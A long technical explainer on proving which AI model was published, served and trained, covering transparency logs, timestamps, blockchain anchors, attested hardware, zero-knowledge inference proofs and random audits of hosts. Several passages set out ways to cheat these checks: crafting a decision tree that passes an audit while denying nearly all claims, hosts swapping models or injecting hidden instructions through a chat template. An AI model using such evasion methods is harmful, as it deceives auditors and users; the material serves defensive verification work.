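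Witnesses don't read the entries, as transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* points out, so they will sign a checkpoint even if it contains a false entry in the publisher's name. The log prevents anyone from hiding the false entry, but someone still has to look for it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the same benefit for the Go programming language, where an attacker who releases a malicious module leaves a public record of it.

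Checking a log for unauthorized entries can be difficult. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why the company moved one of its tools, AICR, to a new version of Rekor, Sigstore's log. NVIDIA wanted to detect entries under its release identity that it hadn't made. The old version couldn't be searched for that identity, so NVIDIA would have had to read the entire log, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Scans of the new version are about a hundred times faster, and one process can keep up.

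Rekor also shows why a log is a poor source of time. In the original version, an entry's time comes from the server's own clock and isn't part of the Merkle tree, so the operator can change it without detection. Sigstore's signing certificates last only ten minutes, so even a routine check depends on that time. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, an attacker who controls the server could make a signature from outside those ten minutes look valid, or deny that a genuine entry exists. Monitors may catch deletions and forks.

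Rekor version 2 no longer issues timestamps. Signing software gets them from a separate timestamp authority, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains, and NVIDIA's tool does not sign if none is available. Adding an entry takes a few seconds because the log handles requests in batches. Sigstore's *rekor evolution* announced that the public service would keep version 1 as its default for the foreseeable future, so a publisher who may need to prove a date should check that the signature file includes a token from a separate authority. The publisher should also store the inclusion proof with the model, because Sigstore plans to replace and freeze its version 2 logs periodically.

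### Blockchain anchors

A publisher who doesn't want to rely on any named authority can put the digest of its signed statement in a blockchain transaction. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry means replacing every later block and getting the network to accept the result.

According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), such an anchor proves that the digest existed no later than the moment the chain recorded it, but not who made the underlying file or whether its contents are true. *snaproot* (Brömme and Yavas, 2026), a related paper on a commercial anchoring service, distinguishes proof of authorship from proof of existence, which remains valid even if the owner loses the private key. For a model, the signature inside the anchored statement provides the evidence of authorship.

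The delay depends on the chain. Bitcoin takes about an hour to confirm a record, while Brömme and Yavas measured less than five seconds on a Solana test network. Bitcoin's timestamps can also be off by an hour or two, because the miners who produce the blocks set them. A free system called OpenTimestamps combines many digests in a Merkle tree and anchors only the root, so one Bitcoin transaction can cover any number of models. The publisher has to keep the path from its own digest to that root to prove that the root includes it.

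The trust assumptions are that no group controls enough of the network to rewrite its history, and that somebody keeps a copy of the old blocks. These are reasonable for Bitcoin, but much less so for a small chain that the publisher and a few business partners run, which is effectively a private log.

| Mechanism | What the arbiter has to trust | Usual delay | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | One authority's honesty, clock and key | Seconds at most | A stolen key discredits every token |
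| Transparency log | Enough honest witnesses, and a separate source for the time | A few seconds | The operator shows people different logs |
| Bitcoin anchor | That nobody can rewrite the chain | About an hour | The publisher loses the path to the anchored root |

These methods all cost little compared with training a model, so a publisher can use more than one. A timestamp token gives a precise time, and an anchor provides separate evidence if the authority later turns out to be corrupt.

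### Two signed roots for one version

Even with accurate dates, a publisher can equivocate, which means committing to two different models under the same name and version. For example, it could give an auditor a signed root for a clean `atlas` 2.0 and give the user a signed root for a backdoored one. Each file matches its root and both signatures are valid, so neither recipient can detect the equivocation alone.

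If the recipients compare the signed statements they received, they have all the evidence they need. The two statements carry the same key, name, version, role and format, but different roots. Only someone with the private key could have signed both, so the publisher can't blame the host, a mirror or the user. The arbiter doesn't have to decide which file is the real `atlas` 2.0. The publisher can still claim that a thief signed one statement, but that claim fails if both signatures have timestamps from before the theft and the period for reporting it has passed.

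A publisher can innocently sign two different roots for the same version of a model. It might correct a typo in the README and sign again without changing the version number, or it might commit to the same file twice with different salts. In the second case, the publisher can clear itself by opening both commitments. The parties can avoid most of these disputes by agreeing that a new root always requires a new version number.

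The two statements are hard to bring together because the auditor and the user may never meet. A public log solves this if users refuse any release that isn't in it. The publisher then has to log both roots, and anyone can see that `atlas` 2.0 appears twice.

A log operator that shows different logs to different people incriminates itself in the same way. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator cheated. If the numbers of entries differ, an investigator has to ask the operator for a consistency proof. Failing to produce one is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence because the operator can blame lost data or an outage.

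### Copying a pending commitment

On most blockchains, a transaction is publicly visible before a block includes it, which makes front-running possible. Suppose the publisher submits the plain digest of a model it hasn't released yet. A rival copies the 32 bytes into its own transaction and offers a higher fee, and the block producer puts the rival's transaction first. If the parties have agreed that the first to register a model owns it, the rival wins as soon as the publisher releases the file. Brömme notes more generally that the order on a ledger can reflect fees, batching and network delays rather than the order of the events themselves.

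The publisher can prevent this by including its public key in the hash of a salted commitment and publishing that commitment before revealing anything. A copy is then useless to a rival, even if it appears in an earlier block. The publisher should reveal the salt, key and model only once the network is very unlikely to reverse the block containing the commitment, which takes about an hour on Bitcoin. If the publisher reveals them sooner, the rival could get a new commitment, made with the rival's own key, into the chain first. The registry must also use the date of the commitment, not the date of the reveal.

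A company could also cheat by posting twenty hidden commitments, each to a different model, and later opening only the one that turned out well. The timestamp on that commitment would be genuine, but it doesn't rule out others. A registry can discourage this by taking a deposit for each commitment and keeping the deposit if the company doesn't open the commitment by a deadline. An auditor can require the company to name one commitment before the audit starts.

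### An audit in the wrong order

The insurer with the private model wants to prove to an auditor that the model is accurate. It can use a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces the auditor of a fact about the committed model without revealing anything else about it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* shows that an insurer that sees the audit data before it commits can obtain a nearly worthless certificate, even though the proof is sound and the commitment is binding.

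The attack is simplest with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by applying a series of tests. The insurer wants to deny as many claims as possible, so it prepares its training data as follows.

1. It includes every audit case with the correct answer.
2. Around each audit case it adds slightly altered copies, two for every feature, all with the answer "deny".
3. It trains a decision tree on this data in the ordinary way, until every branch ends in cases with the same answer.

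The resulting tree classifies every audit case correctly and denies almost everything else. With 1,000 audit cases and 10 features, the insurer needs only 20,000 altered copies. The insurer can then truthfully prove that it trained the committed model correctly on the committed data and that the model passes the test. Requiring a proof of training would not prevent this, because the fraud is in the choice of data.

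In experiments on six standard datasets, trees built in a similar way to be as inaccurate as possible could pass an audit with more than 99% accuracy but score less than 30% on fresh data from the same source. Trees built to deny claims denied nearly 100% of them on fresh data, while the audit showed nothing unusual. The attack could also hide unfairness, with the gap between men and women close to zero in the audit and close to the maximum afterwards. It had an effect even when the attacker knew only a small part of the audit data. Standard statistical tests failed to flag the forged training data, because the attacker can add extra copies of the audit cases until the averages match.

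The results for neural networks are weaker. On one employment dataset, a network averaged about 89% on the audit data and 70% on held-out data over ten runs. That gap is large but far smaller than the one for decision trees, and the paper does not prove that the method works for neural networks in general. Still, developers of language models face the same temptation whenever a test is public, because they can train on its questions.

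The paper also reviews nine published schemes for certifying private models. Three are vulnerable to the attack as designed. Three more don't specify when the provider sees the audit data but suggest using public datasets, which would expose them to it. The remaining three resist it. In one of these, the provider commits to the model, the client commits to the test data, and both put down a deposit before the client reveals the data. The paper criticizes the other six because they prove a fact about one dataset that people are likely to read as a fact about the model, not because their cryptography is wrong.

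The remedy is to change the order. The insurer commits first, the auditor then draws a fresh random sample, and the insurer proves its score on that sample. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and allows a margin δ, so that a model passes if its error on n cases is at most t + δ. A model whose true error is above t + 2δ then passes with probability at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases, the chance that the error rate on the sample differs from the true error rate by more than 2 percentage points is less than 0.1%. If the auditor's target is an error rate of 5%, a model that errs on at most 7% of the sample almost certainly has a true error rate of at most 9%.

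This requires the auditor either to get new data for every audit, because the insurer has seen the old sample, or to use slower cryptography that keeps the sample hidden. The guarantee also covers only cases from the same distribution as the sample. The new order does not prevent cheating on certificates of differential privacy, a property that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The provider can cheat on these by entering the same person's record several times, without knowing any audit data.

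An arbiter who wasn't present also needs evidence that the commitment came first. Panossian (2026) provided such evidence for an experiment on language models, *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, by sealing the study plan in August 2026 with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. The random assignments came from a later output of NIST's randomness beacon, which regularly publishes fresh random numbers. Nobody could have known those numbers when the plan was sealed, so readers can check the order without trusting the author. The insurer could timestamp its signed commitment in the same way, and the auditor could commit to a secret pool of cases and use a later beacon value to choose among them.

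### Renewing old evidence

A dispute about a model may arise decades after its release, when the algorithms behind the evidence are no longer secure. Suppose the publisher and the timestamp authority both used RSA in 2026 and someone breaks RSA in 2040. An attacker could then forge a statement in the publisher's name and a matching timestamp token dated 2026, both indistinguishable from genuine ones.

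Adams and colleagues recommend timestamping old tokens again before this happens. In 2029, say, the user gets a new token from an authority that uses a stronger algorithm. The new token covers the publisher's signature, the first token, and the certificates and revocation lists needed to check them. In 2040 the arbiter starts with the newer token, which shows that the older one existed in 2029, when nobody could forge RSA signatures. The older one then shows that the publisher's signature existed in 2026. A forger in 2040 can't get a token from 2029. The user can renew as often as necessary. It is safer to do so years early, because a renewal after the break is useless and an attacker may keep a break secret.

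If SHA-256 became weak, a dishonest publisher could produce a second file with the same digest, and a new timestamp token on the old signature would not prevent this. Before that happens, the user has to hash the model again with a stronger function and have the new digest timestamped. This requires the original 14 GB file, not just the signatures. Users and archives will probably have to do this, since a publisher has little reason to preserve evidence against itself.

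NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030, which sets a practical deadline for the first renewal. An Ed25519 signature from 2026 doesn't need replacing, but it should have a quantum-resistant timestamp by then. Signatures are easier to protect from quantum computers than secrets are, because users can reject later forgeries by requiring a timestamp from before quantum computers could break the signature scheme. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists.

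The quantum attack on lattice problems from November 2026 doesn't change this plan much. It leaves ML-DSA unbroken at the standard sizes, so there is no good reason to stay with RSA. But evidence that has to last thirty years shouldn't depend on lattices alone. The cryptographers who assessed the attack encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics, which is easy with timestamps. The user can get a token signed with ML-DSA and also anchor the signature in Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps, where the date depends on hash functions and miners' work, not on a signature.

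The services are still moving to post-quantum signatures. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists log witnesses that already offer ML-DSA keys alongside Ed25519 ones. Sigstore expects this move to break compatibility with existing software, which is one reason it has kept the older version of Rekor as its default.

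## Checking that a distributed or hosted model is the committed one

Anyone who holds the model file can hash it and compare the result with the signed commitment, but a customer who only sends queries to a host needs other methods.

### With the file in hand

The user verifies the publisher's signature on the statement, then rebuilds the root using the rules for the statement's format version. If the result equals the signed root, the user has the bytes the publisher signed, apart from any files on the exclusion list.

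A mismatch shows only that something differs. The download may be incomplete, the hub may have added a second format, or the user may have compared version 1.1 with the statement for 1.0. Correcting a typo in the README changes the root, as does inserting a backdoor. To find the difference, the user can compare manifests, or get the digests of the publisher's tree and work down from the root. At each level, the digest of one of the two halves differs from the publisher's, so the user can find a bad chunk among the 1,400 in 11 steps.

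Even then, the user knows which 10 MB are wrong but not who changed them. The publisher can't be held responsible for bytes it didn't sign. To support a complaint against the hub, the user needs the hub's own signature, as distributor, on the file it delivered.

A mismatch is also weak evidence that the model behaves differently. A host that converts the weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers changes every chunk, but most answers will stay much the same.

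Checking individual chunks is useful during a download because the user can test each one as it arrives and stop at the first bad one. Checking only a random sample of chunks is a poor way to detect tampering. If an attacker has altered one chunk, a check of 100 random chunks finds it only 7% of the time, so a user with the whole file should hash all of it.

### A host that shows only its answers

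When a user sends a prompt x to the host and gets back an answer y, the quality of such answers is weak evidence of which model produced them, as the Reflection 70B affair showed. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints they tested failed a check meant to identify a model from its answers.

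Guan proposes that the provider sign each exchange. The signature ties the request to the complete answer, and if the answer is streamed, a chain of hashes reveals any missing or reordered piece. Guan states that the signature doesn't prove which weights ran. A host that has swapped in a smaller model can still sign its answers.

The signature is still needed, because the user has to show that the host sent y and promised the publisher's model. The host should therefore sign a receipt for every answer:

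receipt = Sign(sk_host, (root, x, y, settings, time)).

The settings include the random seed because language models usually choose words partly at random, so two honest runs could differ without it.

Four methods are meant to establish that the output y came from the model committed to by the root. Proof of which model version is running would let an auditor check whether the model in service is the one that outsiders evaluated. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes such proof as technically tractable with current methods.

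### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and produces an attestation, which is a report of the hash signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

An ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights, because the software loads them from disk after the enclave has started. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in enclaves, closes this gap with an open-source tool called Modelwrap:

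1. Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of the model and packs it into a read-only disk image, always in the same way.
2. It cuts the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them, joining 128 digests at a time instead of two.
3. Tinfoil passes the root to the Linux kernel on its start-up command line. The chip includes that command line in its measurement, so the signed report covers the root.
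4. Whenever the serving software reads from the image, a part of the kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree to the root. If the block doesn't match, the software gets a read error instead of the data.

Checking every read with dm-verity is stronger than verifying a signature on the files before loading them, because someone who controls the machine outside the enclave could change the disk after the signature check.

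The overhead is small. Each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte digest, so the tree adds about 0.8% to the image, or roughly 110 MB for the 14 GB model. Building the image took Tinfoil about 4 minutes for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes for a 554 GB one. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks on. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model answers at full speed.

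The attestation proves that a genuine chip started software with a particular measurement, configured to refuse any disk block that doesn't match a particular root hash. Somebody still has to read the software's source code, confirm that it compiles to the measured version, and make sure that it doesn't forward prompts to another machine. The GPU also has to be inside the protected area, since dm-verity doesn't check the weights after they are loaded onto it.

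The chip signs the report but the host signs the receipt, so a cheating host could show an arbiter a genuine report from a machine that never handled the query. The enclave can link the two by generating its own key pair, having the chip include the public key in the report, and signing every receipt with the private key.

The same hardware can also protect the publisher. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the customer's machine qualifies for the key. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns an attestation that covers the challenge, the running software and a fresh transport key. The broker checks the certificates, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the model key so that only the attested software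 can decrypt it.

The broker gets its list of approved software from a policy signed by both the model's builder and the custodian. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF signature on the weights. The protected software must renew its permission regularly. If it fails to, it must stop serving and wipe the key.

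The public evidence that this works is thin. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The demonstration anyone can run is a single Python process with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. In Siddique's own run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The test suite's 91 checks all passed, but they use artificial certificates and skip the GPU's cryptography, so they test the policy's logic but not the hardware.

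In a working deployment, the publisher would know which software could decrypt its model. Users would know less about what was serving them, because a host could fetch the key on the approved machine and still answer some customers from another one.

Both systems depend on the chip's secret key staying secret. An attacker who extracts it can sign any report, and as Pogorelec notes, no one can tell from a valid signature whether the key was authorized or stolen. Researchers have documented physical attacks of this sort. The host is best placed to attempt one because it has the machine in its own building.

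### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. For a public commitment C, a prompt x and an answer y, the host proves that

there exist W and r such that C = Com(W; r) and y = f_W(x),

where W stands for the weights, r for the salt and f_W for the network with those weights. The proof reveals nothing else about W. Anyone can check it, including an arbiter who hears of the matter years later.

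To build a proof, the host translates the network into equations. A multiplication becomes a·b − c = 0, with all numbers taken modulo a large prime. The proof system then randomly combines millions of these equations into a few checks that almost certainly fail if any equation is false.

Numbers modulo a prime have no fractions, so the translation changes the model a little. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) uses networks that store each weight as an 8-bit integer q, with an offset z and a scale s. The real weight is (q − z)·s. The paper replaces s with a ratio of two integers. If q is 200, z is 128 and s is 0.0235, the weight is 1.692. With 3/128 in place of s, it becomes 1.6875. For steps that aren't additions or multiplications, the method precomputes a table of inputs and outputs and proves that each input-output pair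 in the computation appears in the table.

Their work was the first to prove inference for image classifiers of a realistic size. The smallest version, which put the right label among its top five guesses 59.1% of the time, took 163 seconds to prove and under a second to check. The largest reached 79.2% and took 41 minutes to prove and 10 seconds to check. Both proofs were under 7 kB. These times exclude hashing the weights inside the proof, which ties the answer to a published C. That hashing took about as much computation as the inference itself, even with Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs.

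Language models are much larger, and they produce one token (a word or part of one) at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones. In *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), the host only has to prove that the finished answer is the right sequence for the prompt, without replaying that process. The system proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for a version of Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the proving rate to 1,855 tokens per minute.

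FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, extended the method to a model of nearly current size. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

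Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes two phases. In the offline phase, the provider computes the commitment, which takes about 39 minutes and can then be used for about 16 million requests. In the online phase, the provider proves finished answers in batches. The work grows with the 17 billion active parameters rather than all 400 billion, and the software loads the weights onto the GPU one layer at a time, so one 80 GB GPU is enough.

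Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second and that the proof for a 1,024-token request, the largest the prototype can handle, is 18.78 MB. An ordinary processor checks that proof in 17 to 21 seconds. The user also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once. Before FlashProve, proving 1,000 tokens from Maverick took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per request of that length when it can fill a batch of 24, although each batch takes nearly four minutes to finish. A single request takes about a minute.

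Generating the proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing the answer. Few customers would pay for that on every chat message, but an auditor might pay for it on a few hundred test questions.

FlashProve's assumptions are mostly mathematical. It relies on hash functions, so a quantum computer shouldn't break it, and it needs no secret setup. The software is the more likely weak point. Anthropic proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and supplied a slow verifier that is also proved correct in Lean. The everyday verifier, written in C++, gave the same results as the slow one on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol. The prover has not been formally checked. A bug in it could leak information about the weights or make honest proofs fail,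 but it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false proof.

A cheating host will withhold the proof and blame a crash rather than give the user a false proof to show the arbiter. The receipt must therefore include a promise to prove the answer on request within a fixed time, so that failing to do so counts against the host.

### Committing first and opening a random part

A zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation mostly because it covers every step. The host can instead commit to all the steps and let the user check a few of them.

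Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do this with the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. The publisher has already published a vector commitment to the weights. The host runs the model, commits to the full list of activations with a Merkle tree, and sends the root with the answer. Only then does the user choose a random number in the output layer. The host opens it, together with the activations and weights that produced it, and the user checks that

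aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ·aᵢ),

where φ is a simple fixed function. The user picks one of those inputs at random, checks it in the same way, and goes on until the path reaches the prompt.

Suppose φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the activation being checked has inputs 2, 1 and 3 with committed weights 0.5, −1 and 2. Its value should be 1 − 1 + 6 = 6. If the host ran a model that needs less compute and recorded 5 instead, recomputing the activation with the committed weights reveals the mismatch.

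The test covers a whole path of activations because a path connects the answer to the prompt, which the host can't fake. The team first considered testing isolated activations, but differences between two models tend to show up only in the later layers, so a different model would usually pass a test of an early layer.

Proving takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier full proofs, but the guarantee is weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call it *other-model soundness*, meaning that the test catches a host that honestly runs a substantially different model. They show that the test's error is at most the probability that two models with different outputs have similar activations, plus the probability that the test misses activations that do differ. Neither probability has a proven value. In experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the test never missed a model whose behaviour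 was very different, and several attempts to forge convincing activations failed.

*Full soundness* would cover a host that makes up activations in any way it likes. This remains an open problem for language models, because the host can alter the output in subtle ways that checking a random path is unlikely to detect. The openings also reveal actual weights, which is a problem for the insurer's private model but not for the publisher's open one.

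The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems presents CommitLLM, a related protocol for open-weight models. The host keeps its normal GPU software and records a trace as it answers, which adds 12 to 14% overhead. A user can audit an answer by checking the opened trace on an ordinary CPU. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, a routine audit takes 1.3 milliseconds per token. The tests used models with 8-bit weights and activations.

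An audit can take this little computation because checking a matrix multiplication is much easier than doing one, and these multiplications make up nearly all of a network's computation. Suppose the host claims that A·B = D for three matrices with n rows and columns. The user picks a random vector v and compares A·(B·v) with D·v. This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and with exact arithmetic modulo a large prime, a wrong D almost never passes. The project page *Freivalds checks*, named after this test, describes an audit that applies it to every matrix multiplication and recomputes the remaining steps exactly.

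### How many checks are enough

Let p be the probability that a query exposes a cheating host. If the queries are independent, the probability of catching the host at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of catching the cheat, the user needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) queries, where p is the chance that a single query exposes it. That is 59 queries if p is 5% and 299 if p is 1%. Kang and colleagues used a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of missing the cheat, and got 72 and 366. They estimated that proving 72 answers from their smallest classifier would cost about $12, and proving 366 would cost about $61.

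In practice p is a product. Suppose the host swaps the model on 10% of queries, the user audits one query in 50, and an audit catches a swap nine times in ten. Then

p = 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0018.

The user catches the host within 1,000 queries with probability 83.5%, and within 2,500 with probability 98.9%.

Random audits also make computationally heavy proofs practical. In a protocol that Kang and colleagues outline, the host answers without proofs, and both sides put money in escrow and record hashes of the queries and answers. The user may then demand proofs for some of the answers, and a host that can't supply one loses its deposit. If a host using FlashProve had to prove only one answer in 1,000, its extra GPU time would fall from 72–94 times the GPU time used for serving to 7–9% of it.

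The formula fails if the host can tell which queries are tests, because the host could answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. The user should therefore wait until the host has signed its answers, then pick real queries at random to audit. Repetition also doesn't help someone who cares about a single query, such as a medical diagnosis. The chance of catching a cheat on that query is still p, so that query needs a full proof or attested hardware.

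### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Someone else can check the model by running the committed one on the same prompt and comparing the answers, but the answers can differ even when both machines run the committed model correctly.

Computers store most model numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of additions then affects the result. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Hence

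(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A GPU adds up thousands of products in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software library and the timing of the threads, and can vary even between runs on one machine. Changing the order can change the result, usually by a tiny amount. If two candidate words are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may differ too. Comparing hashes of the outputs would then wrongly flag an honest host as cheating.

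Forcing every machine to add in the same order would remove the problem, but hosts would have to give up fast libraries and much of their choice of hardware. *TOPLOC*, a 2025 scheme, commits to selected activations in a form that tolerates small differences. The commitment takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for a 1,000-token answer. A checker reruns the model and compares its activations with the commitment. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

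Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, work out how much difference to allow for each operation and settle disputes by narrowing them down. The model's owner commits to two Merkle roots, r_w for the weights and r_g for the graph, the list of operations and their connections. The owner also runs the model on several types of GPU and publishes how far honest results differ at each operation. The host then answers a query and posts

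C₀ = H(r_w ‖ r_g ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ meta),

where meta records details such as the type of chip and the deadline for challenges. If nobody objects by then, the host gets paid.

Anyone may rerun the model and challenge the result. The host then splits the computation into N parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger names the first part whose output is too far from their own result, and so accepts everything before it, including that part's inputs. The process repeats on that part until one operation is left, and either side loses if it misses a deadline. With ten parts per round, a graph of 1,000 operations takes three rounds.

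The two sides now agree on the inputs to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, but disagree about its output. A worst-case bound on rounding error can settle some cases. For a sum of 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard bound is about 0.02% of the sum of the products' absolute values, and honest rounding can't produce a larger difference. Real rounding errors mostly cancel, so the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than this bound. If a disputed difference is larger than those measured but within the bound, a small committee reruns the operation and votes.

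An attacker who knew the looser bound could add carefully chosen errors and change the result in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, and no honest result failed. The tests covered four models and four types of GPU. The system added 0.3% to the host's response time.

An unchallenged answer shows only that nobody objected in time. The method assumes that at least one challenger with hardware comparable to the host's reruns queries, and that a majority of the committee is honest. If hosts never cheat, challengers earn nothing from winning disputes and may stop checking, so somebody has to pay them to continue. The challenger also needs the weights, which in practice limits the method to open models. Similar games can settle disputes over single steps of training.

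Yao and colleagues chose this approach partly because they considered zero-knowledge proofs impractical for real models. FlashProve has made such proofs more practical for short answers, but it still takes 72 times the GPU time, while this approach adds a 0.3% delay.

### Linking the proof to the signed file

None of these systems uses the digest that the publisher signed. Their commitments cover something derived from the signed files instead.

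| System | What its commitment covers | How to get there from the signed files |
|---|---|---|
| Modelwrap | A disk image of the files | Rebuild the image with the same version of the tool |
| FlashProve | The weights, encoded for the proof system | Encode the weights again, about 39 minutes for Maverick |
| Anchuri and colleagues | A long vector of weights | Put the weights in the agreed order and hash them |
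| TAO | The weight arrays and, separately, the graph | Export the model to a graph and hash both parts |

A dishonest host can exploit the gap by signing a receipt that names the publisher's root while giving the user a commitment C to a smaller model. Every proof the host produces is valid, because the answers come from the model in C, but that model is not the one the publisher committed to.

If a model is public, anyone can check that C corresponds to the publisher's signed root by verifying the downloaded file against the root, applying the conversion, computing the commitment and comparing it with C. If the proof system salts its commitments, the host has to reveal the salt. One careful person can do this check for everyone, and if the host has signed a statement that C belongs to the publisher's root, a failed comparison is evidence against the host. The conversion has to be reproduced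 exactly, because two programs that round halves differently when they reduce weights to 8 bits will produce different commitments from the same file. The statement should therefore name the conversion software and its version.

The better solution is for the publisher to compute C at release and sign it in the same statement as the root. Users then don't have to rely on the host for C, and the publisher can't later deny having claimed that C and the root commit to the same model. That claim could still be false, by mistake or on purpose, but anyone with the file could show that it was.

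With a private model, nobody outside can repeat the conversion. The insurer from the audit example would have to prove in zero knowledge that there are files F and a salt r such that

root = MerkleRoot(F) and C = Com(Q(F); r),

where Q is the conversion. This is possible but expensive, because SHA-256 suits proof systems badly. It processes 64 bytes at a time, so a 14 GB file needs about 219 million steps, and in a conventional proof system each step takes tens of thousands of equations. The total runs to trillions. The insurer would have to do it only once per model, and could avoid most of the cost by building its original tree with a hash function like Poseidon. Alternatively, an auditor who is allowed to see the file can compute both values and sign them, which is much cheaper but means trusting the auditor.

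Many prototypes omit this check. The pipeline on the *Freivalds checks* page starts by exporting the real weights for the proof system, a step the page labels "offline, trusted". A user can check every later step, but has to trust the developer that the exported weights are the original ones.

A proof can also miss changes to the small files, such as the tokenizer and chat template. A proof about a language model usually starts from the numbers that stand for tokens, not from the user's text. If the host swaps the tokenizer or adds hidden instructions through the chat template, the proof is still valid for the tokens the network received. The user can guard against this with little work by taking the tokenizer and template from the signed manifest, converting the prompt on their own computer, and checking that the result matches x in the proof.

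## Linking a committed model to the training run that produced it

The publisher's signature on the root of its 14 GB model shows that the publisher committed to those bytes, but not who trained the model or on what data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can sign them, and a publisher can write "trained" in the role field of its statement even if someone else trained the model.

Some disputes depend on how a model was trained. A customer who paid a provider to fine-tune a model may suspect that the provider skipped half the training steps. If a laboratory reports a record score on a benchmark, its rivals may suspect that the benchmark questions were in the training data.

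Testing the finished model often won't reveal whether the provider tampered with its training. In one *OVIG* experiment, a cheating provider altered small parts of a 10,000-step training run to change ten chosen predictions. It succeeded on all ten for both models tested, while their overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Building a training record

Training is a long series of small updates. At step t, the trainer takes the current weights θₜ, a batch of data dₜ and the optimizer state sₜ (running averages that help to set the size of each update) and computes

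(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ).

The starting point, the update rule f and the sequence of batches determine the final weights, apart from rounding differences. A training record therefore has to fix these inputs before the run and the intermediate results during it. If the publisher trains its 7-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, it produces 1,000 checkpoints.

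1. It hashes the starting weights and optimizer state.
2. It computes a Merkle root over the training data and writes down the rule that puts the data in order.
3. It hashes the training code, including library versions, number formats and the learning-rate schedule.
4. It fixes the random seeds, which control the shuffling of the data and any random steps in the training.
5. It hashes all of this together with its public key to get r₀, signs r₀ and has the signature timestamped.
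6. At the i-th checkpoint it computes the digest Cᵢ of the weights and optimizer state, then extends the chain and signs it:

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ Cᵢ), σᵢ = Sign(sk, rᵢ).

7. At the end it signs a statement that contains r₁₀₀₀, the root of the released model file and the conversion between them. The publisher might train with 32-bit numbers and release 16-bit ones, so the last checkpoint and the released file have different digests.

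Each record depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder a checkpoint without changing all the later records. The publisher could still rewrite and re-sign the whole chain, so the records should be timestamped throughout the run. Someone who fabricates a three-month run in an afternoon can't get timestamps from the previous three months.

The chain takes up only about 100 kB, but 1,000 checkpoints take up 84 TB. In 32-bit numbers, each checkpoint holds 28 GB of weights and 56 GB of state for the widely used Adam optimizer. The publisher can keep every tenth checkpoint and recompute the rest on request, if it can reproduce them exactly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports hashing the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion parameters in about 15 seconds. At that rate, hashing 1,000 checkpoints would take only about four hours.

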